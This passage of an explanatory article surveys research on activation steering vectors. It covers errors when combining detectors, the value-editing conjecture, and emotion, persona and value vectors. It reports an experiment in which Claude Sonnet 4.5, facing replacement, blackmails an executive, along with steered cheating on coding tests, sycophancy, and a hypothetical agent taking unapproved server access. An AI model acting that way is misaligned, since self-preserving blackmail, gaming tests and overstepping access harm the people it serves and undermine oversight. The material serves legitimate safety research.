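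Errors accumulate when a rule uses several detectors. If two detectors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This is nearly the worst case for two detectors, since both would be right 80% of the time if their errors never coincided and 90% if they always did. With ten such independent detectors, all are right only 35% of the time.

A rule can still give the right answer when a detector is wrong, so its accuracy depends on the prompt:

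| Concepts in the prompt | "A and B" is right | "A or B" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 99% |
| One | 91% | 91% |
| Neither | 99% | 81% |

Even 99% may not be enough if the condition is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts contain both concepts and the rest contain neither. "A and B" then fires correctly on 81 prompts and wrongly on 99, so most of its interventions are mistakes. False alarms also affect systems that only monitor a model. *GAVEL* (2026), which applies rules to activation detectors, reports that detectors trained on broad categories such as "cybercrime" often produce many false alarms. *GateWatch* (2026) builds compact Boolean rules from thresholded features and picks the rule that is most accurate on separate validation data. This measures the errors of the whole rule rather than of each detector.

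The behaviour vector can also fail. If a rule needs two detectors to be right, and the vector and each detector independently work 90% of the time, the intended change happens in only about 73% of the relevant cases. Lee and colleagues' results show both detector and vector failures. In NeuralDaredevil, the always-on vector produced refusals to 99% of harmful requests, but the conditional version reached only 83%. If the harmful requests that the detector caught were typical, it caught about 78% of all harmful requests. In Danube 3, the vector itself was weak. The model refused only 77% of harmful requests even with the vector always on, so a perfect detector would not have raised the rate above that.

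## What follows for controlling a model's values?

In his algebraic value-editing conjecture, which grew out of the maze experiments in early 2023, Turner proposed that simple operations on activations can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a language model without retraining it. For example, a developer could compute a "niceness vector" from prompts that invite nice replies and prompts that invite unpleasant ones, and add it whenever the model runs. Turner also suggested subtracting a vector for reasoning about deception.

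### The hope for 2ⁿ settings

In January 2023, Turner gave a 60% chance that such arithmetic could quickly remove or change a language model's values. Turner lowered the estimate to 35% in early March, after several other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later after new results. The prediction was only that such edits are possible. Turner's team treated whether they would work well, deeply or reliably as a separate question.

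The larger hope was that the vectors would combine. If n vectors combine cleanly and a developer can include or leave out each one, there are 2ⁿ configurations, or 1,024 for ten vectors. If the developer can leave out each vector, or add or subtract it weakly or strongly, each has five settings, and ten vectors give almost 10 million configurations.

Later evidence supports the first part of the conjecture much better than the second. Many experiments have changed a trait with a single vector, and Turner claimed credit for the prediction after Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a model steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a study in which vectors for character traits "support algebraic composition". But the figure of 2ⁿ is correct only if each vector keeps its effect whichever others are switched on,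 and in most experiments with two or more trait vectors, it didn't.

It also assumes that the vectors control different things. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an AI agent with vectors for five traits, including deference, persistence and eagerness to use tools. Its subtitle gives the conclusion, "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits". If each of the five vectors moves an agent one step along the same scale, from asking the user to acting alone, the 32 combinations produce only six levels of independence.

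### Does subtracting power-seeking make a model safe?

Suppose a developer subtracts a power-seeking vector and the model then chooses fewer power-seeking answers on a test. Several different changes in the model could produce that score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model has become safer. The table uses the example of an agent that looks after a company's servers. The company has approved the access that the agent's task needs, but the agent could finish sooner by taking extra access.

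| Result of subtraction | Approved access | Extra access | Talk about power | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants | Uses it | Leaves it | Normal | Unchanged |
| The opposite trait | Turns it down | Leaves it | Argues against having any | Unchanged |
| Indifference | Uses it | Takes it | Expresses no preference | Unchanged |
| Silence on the subject | Uses it | Takes it | Avoids it | Unchanged |
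| An unrelated change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Changed |

A model that is indifferent to power can still be unsafe, because it may seek power as a means to other goals, as a driver with no interest in petrol still buys it. The test in the third column therefore has to involve access that would help with the task, since an indifferent agent would ignore useless access.

A two-answer questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, because it offers no neutral answer and tests only what the model writes about power. The developer needs to give the agent tools and record what it does with them, including on tasks where using more access is the right choice. The developer also has to confirm the steering vector's sign, because subtracting an inverted vector would make the model seek power more.

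The agent experiment shows how counting one behaviour can mislead. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls asked the user for help. At higher strengths, the persistence vector only suppressed behaviour, and the agent did not take more steps on its own initiative to compensate. Counting only requests for help could have made the agent seem more independent.

### Emotion vectors and blackmail

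Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's actions as well as its words when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their emotion vectors. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test.

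They then added or subtracted a vector whose length was 5% of the typical activation's, and counted how often the model blackmailed the executive:

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

For both vectors, reversing the sign reversed the effect. This also held for cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the coefficient for "desperate" went from −0.1 to 0.1, where 0.1 means 10% of the typical length, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to 70%. Over the same range for "calm", the share fell from about 65% to 10%.

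The pattern broke down with stronger steering and other emotions. When the researchers subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.1, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair. This doesn't count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would make the model look better behaved than it was. Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate at low strength but lowered it at high strength, again partly because the model revealed the secret instead of threatening to. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so these two vectors don't act as opposites here. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

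In conversations with users who held unlikely beliefs, adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. With "loving" subtracted, the model rejected the idea more bluntly than usual. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Changing the amount of "calm" therefore can't reduce blackmail, cheating and sycophancy together, because adding the vector increases sycophancy and subtracting it increases blackmail and cheating.

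The wording of a reply may not show how a vector has changed the model's behaviour. On a task that asked for an impossibly fast way to add up a list, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. Either adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting the "calm" vector raised this to 100%. The attempts with "calm" subtracted contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT", but those with "desperate" added showed no clear signs of desperation, so a check for desperate language could miss the cheating.

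A separate experiment came closer to editing preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers steered only the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, enough to turn an even choice into one the model makes about 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303 points. But the vectors acted on the descriptions, so they may have changed how attractive each activity seemed without changing the model's standards for choosing. It is similarly unclear whether the cheese vector changed perception or motivation.

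### Subtracting a trait in use or adding it in training

Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts). The method starts from a written description of the trait. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), five pairs of prompts elicit and suppress the trait, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of reply. Subtracting the vector therefore pushes the model toward the replies it gives when told to suppress the trait, which need not be neutral.

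There are two ways to use such a vector against a trait. One is to subtract it while the model writes. The other, preventative steering, is to add it while training the model on new data, then remove it when training ends. A simple calculation shows why adding an unwanted trait during training can help.

Adding a trait's vector during training acts like subtraction in the finished model. Suppose the trait starts at level 0 and the new data push it toward level 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply all 3. If the vector supplies 2 during training, the weights need to supply only 1, and the trait stays at 1 after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 4, the weights have to supply −1, so the trait ends up below its starting level.

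Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared subtraction with preventative steering by teaching Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level. At the settings that did so, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with subtraction and 79% with preventative steering.

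Subtracting "hallucination" therefore removed much of the new knowledge too. Chen and Arditi had suggested that learning to state new facts might make a model more likely to state invented ones, because its original training gave it no basis for either. Subtraction also caused a substantial drop on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering did not.

The calculation also predicts that adding the vector while training on harmless data will push the trait below its starting level. When Chen and Arditi did this with ordinary medical data, the scores for sycophancy and hallucination both fell to about zero.

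But stable MMLU scores don't show that other traits are unchanged. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data full of hallucinations, then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The hallucination column gives each model's hallucination score after training with the vector at a coefficient of 3.

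| Model | Harmful requests met, no vector | Harmful requests met, with vector | Hallucination, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Hallucination scores without the vector were between 89% and 100%, so the vector changed refusals far more than it changed the trait it was meant to control. This is partly because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and preventative steering may have blocked this damage. The side effect was welcome here, but it did not show up in MMLU scores, which never varied by more than 2.1 percentage points as the coefficient changed.

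With a sycophancy vector, the side effects were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the larger Qwen model, unsafe replies rose from 42% to 59% on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on another, and did not change on HarmBench. A developer who ran only one of the three tests could have concluded that the vector made the model safer, made it less safe, or had no effect on safety.

Preventative steering suppressed hallucination much less in Tang and colleagues' study than in Chen and Arditi's. The training data may explain this, since Tang and colleagues used examples of the trait itself and Chen and Arditi used true facts. Tang and colleagues also steered at only one layer, not all of them. They ran each setting once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

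### Values arranged in a circle

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, from psychology, gives a prediction to test against steering vectors. It places values such as power, achievement and benevolence on a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite values conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. If steering vectors matched this circle exactly, the vectors for two values k steps apart would have a cosine similarity of cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

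If values are arranged in a circle with opposing values across from each other, subtracting one value is the same as adding its opposite. A developer who subtracted "power" would therefore push the model toward the opposing value rather than make it neutral about power.

Real vectors fit the circle only loosely. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 before instruction tuning (the training that makes a model follow requests), the similarities between difference-of-means vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory. A method based on sparse autoencoders reached 0.51. After instruction tuning, these figures fell to 0.24 and 0.33. Three methods that optimise a vector directly for the model's output had correlations near zero, although they raised the target values about as well. Two vectors can therefore raise the intended value about equally well and have quite different effects on the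 others.

The circle also appears only if the average vector is subtracted before measuring similarity. The researchers compared replies that express a value with value-neutral ones, so all 20 vectors may share a component for expressing values of any kind. Suppose "power" is (2, 1) and "universalism", concern for the welfare of all people and nature, is (2, −1), where the first number is the shared part. Subtracting "power" lowers an activation's dot product with "universalism" by 3, so both values become weaker. After subtracting the average, (2, 0), the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and subtracting the first is the same as adding the second. Whether subtracting "power" leads to more universalism or less talk of values can therefore depend on whether the average is removed first.

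Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value and measured the model's choices on the other 19. Difference-of-means vectors tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, as the theory predicts. But the scores are relative because the researchers first removed each vector's average effect, so an opposing value could count as lowered if it rose less than the rest. They added the vectors but did not test subtracting them.

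*Value Portrait* (2025) found the same kind of trade-off in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Steering it toward power raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4o's activations, so this steering presumably used prompts. The trade-off may therefore reflect what the model has learned about human values, and not just a side effect of steering vectors. If the effect also works in reverse, steering a model away from power could lower its achievement score.

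Asking a model for two opposed values at once doesn't reliably balance them. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a framework for setting the strength of several values, one of the pair tended to dominate, as conformity did over hedonism. Combining the narrower values that belong to a broad value worked better, and usually had about the same effect as steering toward the broad value directly.

### A control or a probe?

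Steering seems most practical for controlling general dispositions. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits and for traits associated with misalignment. It did worse when the model had to imitate a public figure, which requires specific knowledge. The steered replies were also less coherent, scoring 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and they often drifted from the user's question.

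Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, demonstrate a modest form of value control. They used the Schwartz profiles of 152 survey participants to adapt a model's advice to each person. For each question, a classifier identifies the relevant values, and the system selects the two that matter most to the user. It then adds the vectors for those values, names the values in the prompt, or does both.

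The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Match" is the rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values the advice expresses. An AI judge scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. The adapters in the last row are small sets of extra weights, trained separately for each value.

| Method | Match | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| User's full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
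| Two steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Prompt with the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Vectors and prompt with the relevant values | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and prompt with the relevant values | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The vectors more than doubled the match, and combining them with the prompt gave a better match than either alone. But the prompt alone beat the vectors alone on both measures. Unlike the vectors, the prompt also listed relevant values that the system should play down for this user. Removing that list weakened the match, so this system relied on the prompt's text to play down values.

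The study also bears on whether n vectors can give 2ⁿ settings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined no more than two vectors because larger combinations tended to dilute each vector's effect and made the text less stable. Every method had the most difficulty with self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's existing cautious and helpful character. If so, how far a vector can move a value depends on the values the model starts with.

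Others use steering mainly to find out what a direction does. Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail experiment shows that the "desperate" representation affects the model's actions, which is useful to know even if nobody would deploy that vector. A direction can also be useful without any steering. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identifies one in several open-weight models that is associated with a helpful, professional character, and researchers can monitor it for signs that a model is slipping into another role.

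It is unclear whether larger models will be easier to control this way. Abootorabi and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors matched the circle of values better in larger models of the same family. But the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that the range of usable coefficients narrowed as models grew. Its tests included steering models against facts they had clearly learned, which its author suspects may do more harm than steering against a vague belief. Better-organised value vectors would be of limited use if only a small range of coefficients kept the text coherent.

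The evidence supports using a steering vector as a control at settings that someone has tested. Editing values by algebra would require predicting the effect of an untested setting from the vector's name and sign, which the evidence doesn't support.

### Checks before relying on a vector

A developer should test both signs of a vector at several strengths, even if they plan to use only one. If adding and subtracting it both reduce a bad behaviour, the cause may be general disruption. The test should also record what replaced the behaviour. For a power-seeking vector, this means giving the agent tasks like those in the server example and noting whether it refuses access it needs, takes access it doesn't need, or fails to do the work.

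Every combination intended for use needs its own test, with all the required traits scored in the same reply. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of vectors. Four vectors that can each be added, subtracted or left out give 81 combinations. A failure that occurs in 1% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 replies, so testing all 81 combinations to that standard takes 24,300 replies. Restricting the system to five approved combinations cuts this to 1,500.

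Traits that the vector isn't meant to change also need measuring, each with its own score. *Model vs. User* (2026), which studies value conflicts over long conversations, scores models on the difference between two values, which, as the paper notes, can't show which value moved. If universalism minus power rises by 2, the model may have become more caring, less interested in power, or both. The study that forecast side effects from later layers offers a way to choose which traits to measure first, but its forecasts are wrong too often to replace measurement.

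The measurements should include attempts to break the model's safeguards. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The models largely kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. But they became consistently more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), a weakness that ordinary harmful requests would not have revealed.

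Finally, the developer should compare the vector with a plain instruction such as "Do not flatter the user", using the same prompts and scoring. Instructions suppressed concepts better than subtracted vectors on every model in the earlier comparison, and they can include explicit conditions and exceptions. The developer should also test the two together, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh got a better match from the combination than from either alone, but with weaker reasoning.
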